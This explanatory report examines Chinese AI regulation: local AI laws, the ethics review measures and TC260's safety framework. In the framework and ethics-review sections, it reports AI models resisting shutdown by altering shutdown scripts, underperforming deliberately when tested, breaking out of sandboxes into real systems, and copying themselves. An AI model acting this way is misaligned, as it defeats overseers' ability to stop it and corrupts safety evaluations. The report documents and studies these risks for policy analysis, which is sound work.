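Liaowang describes a common framework behind the drafts. They combine model safety assessment, ethics review, algorithm filing and content labelling, all of which central bodies had already introduced. They also keep the graded supervision of 2022 but base the tiers more explicitly on how people use a product. This suits a medical system or a robot better than a general-purpose model, whose most dangerous use may be unplanned.

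The reported emergency provisions concern content. The drafts of Jiangsu, Wuxi and Hangzhou would require providers of generative AI to prevent illegal output and to set up content review and emergency handling. In the Nanjing and Hangzhou drafts, "early warning" now refers to monitoring AI's effects on employment, and Hangzhou would also act against companies that use AI as a pretext for abusive layoffs. Guangdong's 2023 policy promised warning of disasters from general AI, but for that province *Liaowang* mentions only a clause on the token economy (tokens are the units in which companies meter and sell AI output). A magazine survey could easily omit a safety clause, so this doesn't establish that Guangdong dropped the idea.

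Guangzhou's revised draft has the most concrete provision on human control. It would forbid anyone to research or apply AI without an effective safety intervention mechanism in settings that affect personal or property safety, such as self-driving cars and medical assistance. The reference to property might even cover an agent that handles bank accounts. A model that helps a user plan a cyberattack would fit the clause less well, since the problem there is the user's intention rather than the operator's inability to intervene.

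Jiangsu's draft would require providers in fields such as public administration, healthcare, finance and justice to explain an algorithm's decision when an affected person asks. *Liaowang* links this duty to the need to keep AI under human control, and cites recent disclosures of agents acting in untrustworthy ways during training. The link is weak, because someone refused a loan could find out why, but a laboratory would gain no new way to detect or stop a misbehaving agent. The reported clauses that mention agents all treat them as products to develop.

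None of these accounts describes a new penalty for breaking a safety duty.

### What a city may not do

The national Legislation Law reserves crimes, the basic civil system and the basic rules of foreign trade for the central legislature. A city therefore can't make the reckless release of a dangerous model a crime, rewrite the basic rules on who pays for the damage, or set up its own export controls on model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model). Under the national Administrative Penalty Law, a local regulation can create lesser penalties such as fines, but not detention or the loss of a business licence. In 2022, Shenzhen could therefore have set a fine for skipping a risk assessment, as long as national law left room for it.

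An ordinary city also cannot easily fit a rule on how a laboratory trains its models under any of the subjects on which it may legislate. It must then wait for provincial approval, which took four weeks for Suzhou. Hangzhou waited three months for approval of an earlier regulation on connected vehicles, according to the official text of *杭州市智能网联车辆测试与应用促进条例* (2024).

Shenzhen and Xiamen have more freedom when they legislate as special economic zones. The Chinese text of *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022) is based on the "basic principles" (基本原则) of national laws and State Council regulations, which leaves room to depart from their details. CSET's English version omits the phrase. This freedom applies only inside the zone, and Article 3 of Shanghai's regulation similarly limits that regulation to activities within the city. A developer could train a model in another province and offer it online everywhere.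 Shenzhen or Shanghai might act against the service locally, but would have little control over the training.

Experts and local lawmakers interviewed by Liaowang accept much of this. They want national law to settle who is responsible for AI, what rights citizens have, and how to govern systems that cross regional borders.

### A trial of safety rules, or a race for investment?

Chinese officials often present local AI legislation as a trial for the whole country, and there is good evidence that they mean it. Shenzhen's official explanation, in CSET's translation, cites an October 2020 reform plan in which the central authorities told the city to take the lead in exploring AI and other new fields. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (陈, 2026) that local and experimental legislation can provide experience for a future national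 law. Local governments also learn from one another. With no national AI law to follow, Jiangsu's drafters drew on Shanghai and Shenzhen to define the AI industry, according to Xinhua Daily's *“词元”首次写入江苏省地方性法规* (2026).

But a trial is useful only if someone checks the results, and the one evaluation that *Liaowang* describes suggests that Shenzhen has learned more about promoting AI than about making it safe. Shenzhen's congress inspected how the city had applied its regulation, and reportedly found that officials had published many possible uses for AI but put too few into practice. The account does not mention whether high-risk applications were assessed or whether those assessments found anything.

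The first evidence of competition is the support the regulations offer to industry. Shanghai's Article 28 encourages leading Chinese and foreign AI companies to set up headquarters in the city, and ITHome reported that the head of the city congress's legislative affairs commission described the regulation as basically a promotion law. Guangzhou's draft offers land on flexible terms, public investment funds, and help with housing and healthcare for sought-after staff. Nanjing's officials argued for their bill by complaining that many new products couldn't find a use, according to *制度破冰激活科创势能* (郑, 2026).

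Hangzhou's drafters were especially open about their motives. Their explanatory note, *《杭州市促进具身智能机器人产业发展条例（草案）》起草说明* (2025), refers to "seizing the initiative" (抢占先机) and to robot companies' growing calls for government support. *China's first embodied AI robotics regulation takes effect in Hangzhou* (2026) reports that lawmakers visited such companies during drafting and finished in under a year, which is fast for local legislation. The city already had over half of China's humanoid robot market. Local governments also compete by setting up AI departments. Xinhua's *Local Chinese governments establish dedicated AI departments* reports that a district of Guangzhou opened an AI bureau in December 2025, partly to attract leading companies.

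A city may hope both to win companies and to influence national law, but these motives lead to different expectations about costs. A city competing for investment would readily repeat duties that companies already have under central rules, since this costs them little, but would hesitate to add new ones. Most of the reported safety clauses of 2026 fit that pattern. Guangzhou's intervention requirement and Jiangsu's duty to explain are better candidates for a real trial because they could force companies to change their products, though neither would give a frontier developer much reason to train its models elsewhere.

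## How does ethics review of AI projects work?

Ethics review is one of the central requirements that the local drafts of 2026 repeat. It covers more of an AI laboratory's work than the CAC's filing system does, because it applies to research and development and can cover a model that the laboratory never releases. A committee, usually the laboratory's own, examines the project in advance. For a short list of high-risk work, a panel of outside experts then checks the committee's opinion.

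Two documents set out the procedure. One, the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), covers all of science, from gene editing to AI, and has applied since 1 December 2023. Ten bodies issued it, including the science committee of the Central Military Commission, after the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission agreed, according to the notice accompanying the Chinese text.

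The second document, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), covers only AI. The industry ministry (MIIT) and nine other departments issued it on 20 March 2026 with immediate effect, but the ministry did not announce it until 3 April, as Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported. The 2023 measures apply to anything the 2026 measures don't cover. Wei Yiming, an industry expert quoted in Yao's *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (2026), called the newer measures an "extension, refinement and improvement" of the existing framework, which seems right because most of the procedure dates from 2023.

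### The three tiers

Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes an English translation, describes three tiers of review: by a committee inside the organisation, by an outside service centre, and by experts in a government-led process.

An organisation that works on AI must set up an internal ethics committee if its research involves "sensitive" areas of science ethics. Neither document defines these areas. The 2026 measures refer back to this duty from 2023, so Geopolitechs' commentary overstates it in saying that every university, institute and company developing AI must have a committee. The public draft of the 2026 measures, the Chinese Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025), had instead required organisations "with the necessary prerequisites"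 to have a committee.

The measures cover AI research and development in mainland China that may create ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. An organisation without a suitable committee must still have such a project reviewed, and commissions a service centre to do it. A province or central department may set up a centre within an existing institution. Centres must have full-time staff and can also offer training and advice. An official explanation published in 中国电子报, a trade newspaper, presents these services as a way to lower compliance costs, with extra help for small firms.

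Listed high-risk projects need a second review, called the expert review, after they pass the first or second tier. State-owned companies under the central government, and universities and institutes attached to central bodies, apply for it to the central department in charge of them. Everyone else, including private AI companies, applies to the province.

The second and third tiers can overlap, because a province may hire a service centre to do the expert review. The final 2026 text bars a centre from doing both reviews of the same project, a safeguard that the 2025 draft lacked.

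### From application to decision

A committee has at least seven members, who serve terms of up to five years. They must include specialists in the relevant science, ethics and law, people of different genders, and people from other organisations. For AI, the 2026 measures specify expertise in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The organisation must provide the committee with staff, an office and money, and protect its independence.

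To apply for ethics review, the project leader submits three sets of documents. The first is a project plan covering the team, funding, algorithms, data sources, testing methods, intended products and expected users. The second is a risk assessment, with plans for monitoring, early warning, prevention and emergencies. The third is a signed promise to follow ethics and research integrity requirements.

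The final text narrowed the risk assessment in a way that matters a good deal for frontier risk. The 2025 draft required applicants to assess the risks arising from "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of the technology, whereas the final text covers only the risks of its expected application (预期应用). A team building a coding model could therefore describe the risks of programmers using it without mentioning criminal use. A committee may still ask about criminal use, since public order is within the scope of the measures.

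The committee then examines six matters:

- **Human well-being:** whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- **Fairness:** whether the choice of training data and the design of the system guard against bias and the exploitation of workers by algorithms.
- **Controllability and trustworthiness:** whether the system holds up in open environments, extreme situations and under interference; whether users can control, guide and intervene in it; and whether the team has plans for continuous monitoring and emergencies.
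- **Transparency:** whether the team discloses the system's purpose, logic and potential risks, and uses effective technical means to make it more explainable.
- **Accountability:** whether logs make each stage of the data, model and system traceable, and whether the staff are qualified.
- **Privacy:** whether the team protects personal data throughout.

Under the general procedure, at least five members meet, and a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of those present. The committee has 30 days from accepting the application to decide, and can extend this in complex cases. It can approve the project, send it back for revision and a new review, or reject it. The Chinese term for the second option (修改后再审) means "review again after modification", though Geopolitechs translates it as "approval after modification". The applicant can appeal to the same committee within three working days. If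 the grounds are sufficient, the committee has seven working days to decide again.

A simplified procedure needs only two committee members. It covers projects whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, small changes to approved projects, and follow-up checks where little has changed. If the members disagree, have doubts or reach a negative opinion, the project moves to the general procedure. In public emergencies, a committee should normally finish its review within 72 hours.

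### Follow-up and penalties

The committee continues to oversee a project after approving it. The project leader has to report changes in risk promptly, and the committee normally checks each project at least once every 12 months, or every six months if the work is on the expert review list. It can suspend or terminate a project, a power that neither Shanghai's nor Shenzhen's city ethics committee has.

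The 2023 measures list the main violations: faking review documents, starting work without approval, going beyond what the committee approved, skipping a required expert review, and obstructing a review. Committee members can also face penalties, for example if they help to falsify documents or neglect their duties. Neither the 2023 measures nor the 2026 measures set a fine. For penalties, the 2026 measures refer investigators to the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress.

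This is probably because the documents have a modest legal rank. The ministries issued both as numbered notices, whereas a full ministry rule needs a signed order. Both still impose duties that a laboratory would be unwise to ignore.

The organisation is also the first to investigate violations among its own staff. If the organisation itself or its leadership is under suspicion, the department above it investigates instead. A private company usually has no such department, so the province's science department would organise the investigation.

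### What the 2026 measures changed

| Point | 2023 measures, for all sciences | 2026 measures, for AI |
|---|---|---|
| No suitable committee | Use another organisation's committee | Use a service centre |
| Application | Project plan, risks, prevention and emergency plans | Also algorithms, testing methods, expected users, and plans for monitoring and early warning |
| Criteria for AI | One paragraph on data and algorithms | Six headings |
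| Decisions named | Approve, approve with changes, revise and review again, or reject | Approve, revise and review again, or reject, with room for others |
| Deadlines for appeal | None | Three working days to appeal, seven to decide again |
| Emergency review of listed work | 72 hours, including the expert review | 36 hours for the stage before the expert review |
| Who keeps the list | Science ministry | Industry and science ministries, with other departments |
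| Work on the list | Seven kinds, three of them about AI | The same three kinds of AI work |
| When expert review is unnecessary | State approval or similar regulation already covers ethics | The same, but naming registration and filing for generative AI, recommendation algorithms and synthetic media |

The 2026 measures also add a chapter on support, which promotes ethics standards, shared datasets, tools for auditing models, and training for specialists. Geopolitechs considers this the framework's most distinctive feature because it turns ethics review into something companies can buy from outside. Geopolitechs also reports that companies must now submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, but no article of the measures contains that requirement.

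### Which AI work needs the expert review?

The list covers the development of:

1. systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions, or life and health;
2. algorithm models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion and society or guide social consciousness;
3. highly autonomous systems for automated decisions in settings with safety risks or risks to personal health.

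For these, the province or central department appoints a panel with at least five specialists in the field, along with experts in areas such as ethics and law. Panel members may not review decisions made by their own committee. Within 30 days, the panel checks whether the committee's opinion followed the rules and weighed the risks reasonably, taking account of "the actual situation of China's S&T development". The last criterion gives the panel some room to favour a project that the state considers important. Two-thirds of the panel must approve, and the committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion.

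The list has no threshold for computing power, number of parameters or scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. A model that could help design a pathogen, find flaws in a power grid's software or deceive its testers is on the list only if it fits one of the three descriptions. The four other kinds of work on the 2023 list are biological or medical, and one is the synthesis of new species with a major effect on human health or the environment. A laboratory that used AI to create such an organism would need an expert review, but a company that trained a model capable of explaining the method to others might not need one.

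Many frontier models may still be covered by the list's second item, which concerns public opinion. A large language model can write persuasive text for millions of people, and the item covers models as well as finished services. But a panel reviewing a model for that reason would have no particular cause to test its knowledge of chemistry. The panel might never see the model, because filing can replace the expert review if the filing process already covers ethics. If officials accept the CAC's filing as a substitute, a company could replace the only outside examination of its research with a check on what its chatbot tells users.

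The first tier covers more projects than the list does. Any AI project that may endanger life, health or public order needs approval from a committee or a service centre, and it is hard to argue that a model with real biological or cyber capabilities poses no such danger. So ethics review covers dangerous capabilities in principle, but mostly at the tier where the company reviews itself. The ministries may adjust the list whenever they see a need, so they could change this without rewriting the measures by adding a fourth item for models above a certain scale or capability.

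### An autonomous agent goes through review

Suppose that a private laboratory wants to train an AI agent that can work for days on its own, write and run code, and rent computing power. Its engineers worry that the agent might get around restrictions or resist being stopped. The worry is realistic: The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026. (A sandbox is a closed environment that is meant to keep a program away from other systems.)

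Concern about loss of control should first come up in the team's own risk assessment. Chinese officials wouldn't find it out of place there. CCID's *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), a set of slides from a think tank under MIIT, lists loss of control among five ethical risks of AI, with violations of personal rights, discrimination, harm to society and unclear responsibility. But the team could also conclude that an office assistant poses no serious ethical risk. It then wouldn't apply for review, and the ethics committee might never hear of the project.

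If the team does apply, the committee chooses the procedure. If it thinks of the agent as ordinary office software, it might send the application to two members under the simplified procedure. Either member could move the application to a full meeting by expressing doubt, but they would need to know enough about agents to see a reason for doubt.

The full meeting is the best opportunity to raise the concern, under controllability. Members can ask how a person would stop the agent, what happens if it copies itself to a rented server, and who watches it overnight. But the controllability criterion concerns the user's ability to intervene and does not mention systems that hide what they are doing or work against the intervention. A laboratory could satisfy the wording by showing the committee a stop button that works in every demonstration. The committee could demand harder tests, such as CAICT's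 safety benchmark, which has covered deception and loss of control since February 2026, according to AI Safety in China. The measures do not require a committee to use this or any other test.

Next, the committee decides whether the project is on the expert review list. The third item covers autonomous systems built for settings with safety or health risks. An agent that controls machinery in a chemical plant clearly fits. An agent for general office work is a harder case, because the laboratory can say that it has no such setting in mind. But the word for safety here, *anquan*, can also mean security, so a broad reading could cover network security and include an agent that runs code on outside servers. The laboratory's own committee makes this judgement first, and if it decides that the list doesn't apply, the project doesn't go to the outside panel.

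Timing is a further problem, and I think it is the most serious one.

Ethics review comes from medicine, where a committee can judge much of the danger from the plan of a trial. A plan for training an agent reveals far less, because nobody knows exactly what the agent will be able to do until it has been trained. Evidence that the agent evades restrictions would appear months after approval. The project leader would then have to report the change in risk, but may well be the person who most wants the project to continue. If the leader doesn't report it, the next scheduled check could be up to a year away, or six months for listed work, and a company can finish and release a model in that time. Anyone may also report a violation to the company or the authorities, but neither document protects employees who do.

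### The provincial pilot of 2026

On 9 May 2026, MIIT announced a pilot programme to put the new measures into practice. It covered provincial-level regions that host national pilot zones for AI industrial innovation and application, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Each region nominated one or two cities and had until 20 May to submit its plans. The pilot ran from 1 June to 30 November. It required companies and research institutions to conduct ethics reviews, according to MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026).

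SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, gives the details. The regions and their pilot cities had to:

- refine the provincial rules on ethics review and set up coordination between city departments;
- guide organisations in forming committees, and explore service centres for those without one;
- review real AI projects, using existing guidelines on ethical risk and generative AI;
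- create a procedure for expert review and carry out at least three such reviews;
- help turn what they learned into technical standards, and try out certification of companies' ethics management;
- build channels for sharing information and reporting risks between city, province and ministry.

The ministry wanted the programme as a whole to produce a database of risk cases, a set of technical tools and more than five standards. It checked progress every month and promised successful regions publicity, favourable policies and funding.

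Three expert reviews in six months is a low minimum. If officials read the list's second item broadly, a region with many AI companies would have far more than three models to examine. The ministry may have wanted only to test the procedure, or it may expect filing to take most chatbots off the list. The reviews could still have a lasting effect, because the ministry plans to use their results when it updates the list. A province that reviewed an autonomous agent and found the third item too narrow could report that directly.

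Results are scarce so far. The ministry said at a press conference on 26 August that it was organising ethics review in several cities (新京报, 2026, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*). The report gives no number of reviews or rejections. It quotes a wider aim of keeping AI under human control over the five years to 2030, with work on risk monitoring and value alignment.

Some places had written their own review rules before the pilot. Chongqing's science bureau (2024), in *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引*, extended review beyond the development of AI to its management, supply and use. That could cover a hospital or factory that buys an AI agent, which the national measures may not cover because they focus on research and development.

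### Can a company review itself?

Companies began setting up ethics committees before they had to. In April 2023, 顾, 尤 and 郑 (2023) wrote in *简评《科技伦理审查办法（试行）（征求意见稿）》*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, that many AI companies were already experimenting with them. What the committees do is more informative than how many there are, but there is little public evidence about it.

ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Mobilizes Tech Champions to Standardize State-Managed Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes visits by the World Internet Conference's AI committee to Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and three security companies. The visitors reported that the companies had built controls into every stage from training to release, including internal safety evaluations. But the companies were members of the visitors' own organisation, and having safety controls does not mean a company has an ethics committee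 that can stop a project.

The obvious objection is that a company appoints and pays for the committee, employs many of its members, and then asks it to approve the company's most valuable products. If the committee rejected a flagship model, its members might lose their bonuses or jobs.

The measures partly address the concern that companies review their own projects. Committees must include people from outside the company, and members must withdraw when they have a conflict of interest. For the riskiest work, the expert panel provides a check that the company doesn't control. *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (周, 孙 and 周, 2024), published in a Chinese journal of medical ethics, praised the combination of a list of such work and expert review as a new model for handling larger ethical risks. Internal review also has a practical advantage, because a company's own committee can see the training plans,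 question the engineers and intervene early, while an outside regulator would often learn about a project only once it was finished.

This reply is much stronger for listed projects than for others. The measures set no minimum share of outside members, so a committee of seven could apparently have just two. The committee also decides whether a project goes to the expert panel, so the outside check depends on the judgement it is supposed to correct. Service centres are more independent, but the measures don't specify who pays them, and a centre that depended on fees from laboratories would have reason to be lenient.

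A stronger arrangement would be to place independent monitors inside AI companies. Anthropic, the American AI developer, has advocated this, and The Standard reports that China has not proposed it. A more modest improvement would be to give committees better guidance on what to ask. The 2026 measures allow scientific societies to write detailed guidelines for their fields. A national society for science and technology ethics, whose tasks include norms and standards, opened at Fudan University in November 2026, according to WAM's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026).

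Publishing the results would also help. Organisations must register their committees and listed projects on a national platform, and their reports on 2026 are due by 31 March 2027. Those reports could show how often committees rejected or suspended an AI project in the first year of the new measures, but neither document requires the ministries to publish them.

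## How seriously do central bodies take loss of control and catastrophic misuse?

The ethics review measures require committees to check that people can control an AI system, but contain little about how control might fail. Central bodies address that question most fully in the AI Safety Governance Framework, non-binding guidance that the standards committee TC260 has published each September since 2024 under the CAC's direction.

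Over its three versions, the framework has become much more specific about loss of control, and by July 2026 Xi Jinping was using some of the same vocabulary. Central documents treat biological and chemical weapons less consistently. Development remains the main goal. In the 2026 version, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务).

### Three versions in three years

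The series began with TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). Its stated aims were to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal, and to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, TC260 already wrote in this version that it could not rule out future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control.

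The rest of version 1.0 was fairly general. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares it to a declaration of goals and principles. In ChinaTalk's May 2026 podcast *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it "super high level".

In version 2.0, TC260 added a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence to the scenario. It also added a governance principle on preventing loss of control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a new appendix that puts human control first among the principles of trustworthy AI. Under the appendix, people should keep the final decision at critical stages, and developers should consider circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.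 China Daily reported that Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a commentary that the new governance principle must guard against runaway risks to human survival.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September 2026. Its drafters included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology support centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In a state television interview, 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said the main change was greater attention to agents, because AI had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks and agents' online actions can now have physical effects.

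| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Future AI might copy itself and seek power | Adds a sudden leap in intelligence, a principle and emergency controls | Adds reported cases of deception and refused shutdown, and a remark on self-improvement |
| Weapons | AI might help malicious actors learn about nuclear or biochemical weapons | Explains how training data and search tools could spread such knowledge | Principles call for study of norms on "catastrophic risks" |
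| Cyberattacks | AI could automate attacks | Remains a concern | A subsection, including attacks that an agent starts itself |
| Open models | Little | Flaws spread downstream; criminals can train malicious versions | Users can remove safeguards; developers can't fix every copy |

### Loss of control in version 3.0

TC260 sorts the risks into three classes:

- **Inherent risks** come from flaws in the technology itself, including models, algorithms, training data, computing facilities and supply chains.
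- **Application risks** arise when people use AI, or misuse it. They include risks from agents, robots and cyberattacks.
- **Derivative risks** are wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. TC260 puts AI escaping human control here, as an extreme possibility.

TC260 puts the extreme case of loss of control under derivative risks, but milder forms appear in its other two classes. Inherent risks include "behaviour that departs from expectations" (行为偏离预期), in which a model might acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. Application risks include an agent that attacks a computer system on its own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task.

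A boxed passage gives three examples from industry reports, without naming the models. Some models refused to stop after a user ordered a shutdown, and changed or disabled the shutdown script to keep running. Others recognised that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a more favourable result. Others, trying to raise their test scores, broke out of isolation and into real outside systems. This third example resembles a July 2026 case mentioned in The Straits Times, in which escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

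TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges both people's ability to control and interrupt AI and the validity of safety evaluations. Chinese policy relies heavily on these evaluations, but a good result is weak evidence that a model is safe if the model can hide an ability during a test. Officials are still working on more basic problems. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needed routine professional testing for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of safety guardrails. Such testing would not necessarily reveal a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

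In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency, in which models optimise and recursively improve themselves. It adds that whether the speed and direction of this process will go beyond what humans can foresee and control "requires attention and vigilance" (需要予以关注和警惕). TC260 is cautious about the outcome but treats self-improvement as already under way, whereas version 1.0 discussed loss of control as a possibility for future AI.

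The principle of "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" contains the most direct statement of policy. It classifies out-of-control behavior by agents as a "prominent risk" (突出风险) and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. A separate appendix applies this to agents in detail. But the principle imposes no duty on companies and gives officials no power to stop a training run.

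### Cyberattacks, weapons and open models

Version 3.0 has more detail on cyberattacks than on most other severe harms. TC260 describes attackers who can carry out complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language, and who might build and spread autonomous cyberweapons. Defences that depend on fixed rules and known samples could fail. Version 3.0 also discusses research and tests in which advanced models completed multi-step simulated attacks and broke through the limits of the test environment. Misuse and loss of control overlap here, because the abilities that make an agent useful to a criminal also make it more dangerous when it exceeds its instructions.

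Version 2.0 went well beyond its predecessor on weapons. Sheehan and Singer think it may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model involves knowledge with both civilian and military uses. TC260 warned of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which extremists could obtain through models that search outside sources before answering.

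One of its proposed remedies was to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data. This could make a model less knowledgeable, but it would do little about the search tools that TC260 itself identified. A model that can retrieve a technical paper and explain it does not need to have been trained on that paper.

According to a commentary in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, version 3.0 covers all the catastrophic risks that concern American policymakers, as well as a much wider range of dangers, including illegal information that threatens the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare" and the loss of cultural diversity. TC260 also classes foreign export controls that cut China off from chips and software as an inherent AI safety risk. The framework's length is therefore a poor guide to how much of it concerns frontier risk.

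Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, pose a harder choice for central bodies because the government wants Chinese companies to keep releasing them. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. TC260 noted that flaws in a base model could spread to everything users build on it, and that criminals could more easily train "malicious models". The only countermeasure it proposed was stronger assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

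In version 3.0, TC260 adds that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that a developer cannot update every copy. In the same paragraph, it criticises closed models because their safety rules are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit. Both criticisms are fair, but a company can correct or withdraw a closed model, while nobody can recall an open one after thousands of people have downloaded it.

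China's leaders have so far accepted the risk of open-weight models. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi urged the audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have predicted restrictions since early 2025, but the releases have continued. New Chinese export controls on AI did not change this, judging by an October 2026 headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* that called them "not the end of open weight".

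### How the framework grades a system

TC260 introduced a grading method in version 2.0 and keeps its three factors in version 3.0, where Appendix 1 sets out the grading principles. The factors are:

1. what people use the system for;
2. how intelligent it is;
3. how widely people use it.

Regulators in each sector are supposed to turn these into detailed rules, and companies should match their precautions to the resulting grade.

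Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. China Briefing, a business publication, describes a resulting draft that makes the method more concrete. Assessors look at the setting, the system's abilities and its type of task, which can be generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously. They then judge how likely and how severe harm would be, and assign one of five grades: low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major. If more than one grade could apply, they use the highest.

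An AI agent that helps run a provincial electricity grid might watch for faults, plan repairs, and open or close switches without asking an engineer.

- **Use:** The setting is critical infrastructure, where a mistake could cut power to homes and hospitals. This points to a high grade before anyone considers the model.
- **Intelligence:** The agent plans several steps ahead and acts without approval, so its task is autonomous control.
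- **Scale:** It serves one province, which in China can mean tens of millions of people.

Careful testing might make a serious failure unlikely, but the possible damage is so large that "major" seems the natural grade. If one error could black out the whole province, assessors might choose "extraordinarily major". The company could probably lower the grade by requiring an engineer to approve every switching operation. The agent would then support decisions rather than make them, so "relatively serious" would be easier to defend. This gives the company a useful incentive to keep a person in charge.

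The method works less well for the general-purpose model underneath the agent. A model that its developer uses only in the laboratory is hard to grade, as it is under Guangdong's risk tiers. It has no public use and few users, so its grade depends almost entirely on its intelligence. But general ability is an imperfect guide to danger, because two equally capable models may differ greatly in how much they can help someone make a pathogen. Assessors could count such help when they judge severity, but they would need test results.

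### What China's leaders have said

High-level statements are shorter and vaguer than the framework but carry much more authority. In July 2024, the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee on long-term reform, called for a system of AI safety regulation. It did not define the risks, and *anquan*, the word translated here as "safety", could cover both forbidden content and catastrophic accidents.

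Xi went further at a Politburo study session in April 2025, describing the risks of AI as unprecedented and calling for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. The Central Committee's October 2025 recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, repeated more familiar calls for better laws, application norms and ethics rules for AI. They also listed AI with nuclear technology, biology and space among the fields in which China should strengthen its national security capacity.

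In his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi told the authorities to pay close attention to AI's inherent and derivative risks and said AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times. CNAS adds that he described AI as "advancing at a staggering speed" and again asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

The framework's drafters and Xi's speechwriters seem to have borrowed terms from each other, and at the least they are drawing on the same ideas. TC260 had already called its risk classes "inherent" and "derivative", and Xi's trio of monitoring, early warning and emergency response reappears in version 3.0's principle on loss of control.

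Officials became more specific in September 2026. The Standard reports that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance against frontier models bypassing test environments, evading safety limits and attacking real systems. Her warning describes behaviour that a laboratory could test for, unlike Xi's phrase about human control. According to a Concordia AI headline from 10 September, the regulator also raised risks where AI meets biology.

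The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote on 13 September that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure. He was mainly concerned with foreign cyber capabilities, and a country can take that threat very seriously without worrying much about losing control of its own models.

The foreign ministry and state media responded to American warnings about human extinction with criticism. *China Daily* called proposals by American AI leaders to moderate frontier development a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fearmongering", Channel NewsAsia reported. A day later, Guo called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders'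 Warnings* (2026). Chinese officials can believe that AI may escape control and still suspect that an American proposal to slow down would keep China behind.

### Did 2026 overtake CAICT's ranking?

Few Chinese official or semi-official texts rank AI risks against one another. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, did so in a 58-page report in November 2025, using three variables: the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. AI Safety in China describes the results:

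- **High priority:** risks with serious consequences and high likelihood that current systems already show.
- **Medium priority:** leaks of data from chatbots in certain industries, which are likely but less severe.
- **Medium-low priority:** self-awareness and loss of control in AGI, which would be extremely severe but which CAICT considered unlikely in the near term.
- **Low priority:** risks from applications that are still at an experimental stage, or that can do only limited damage.

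CAICT therefore ranked the possible loss of human control below data leaks from chatbots. It also recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation, so the ranking reflects which risks to govern first rather than how severe they would be. But a very severe risk can deserve urgent work even if it is unlikely, especially when defences take years to develop. CAICT gives this little weight because its method assigns lower priority to risks from immature technology.

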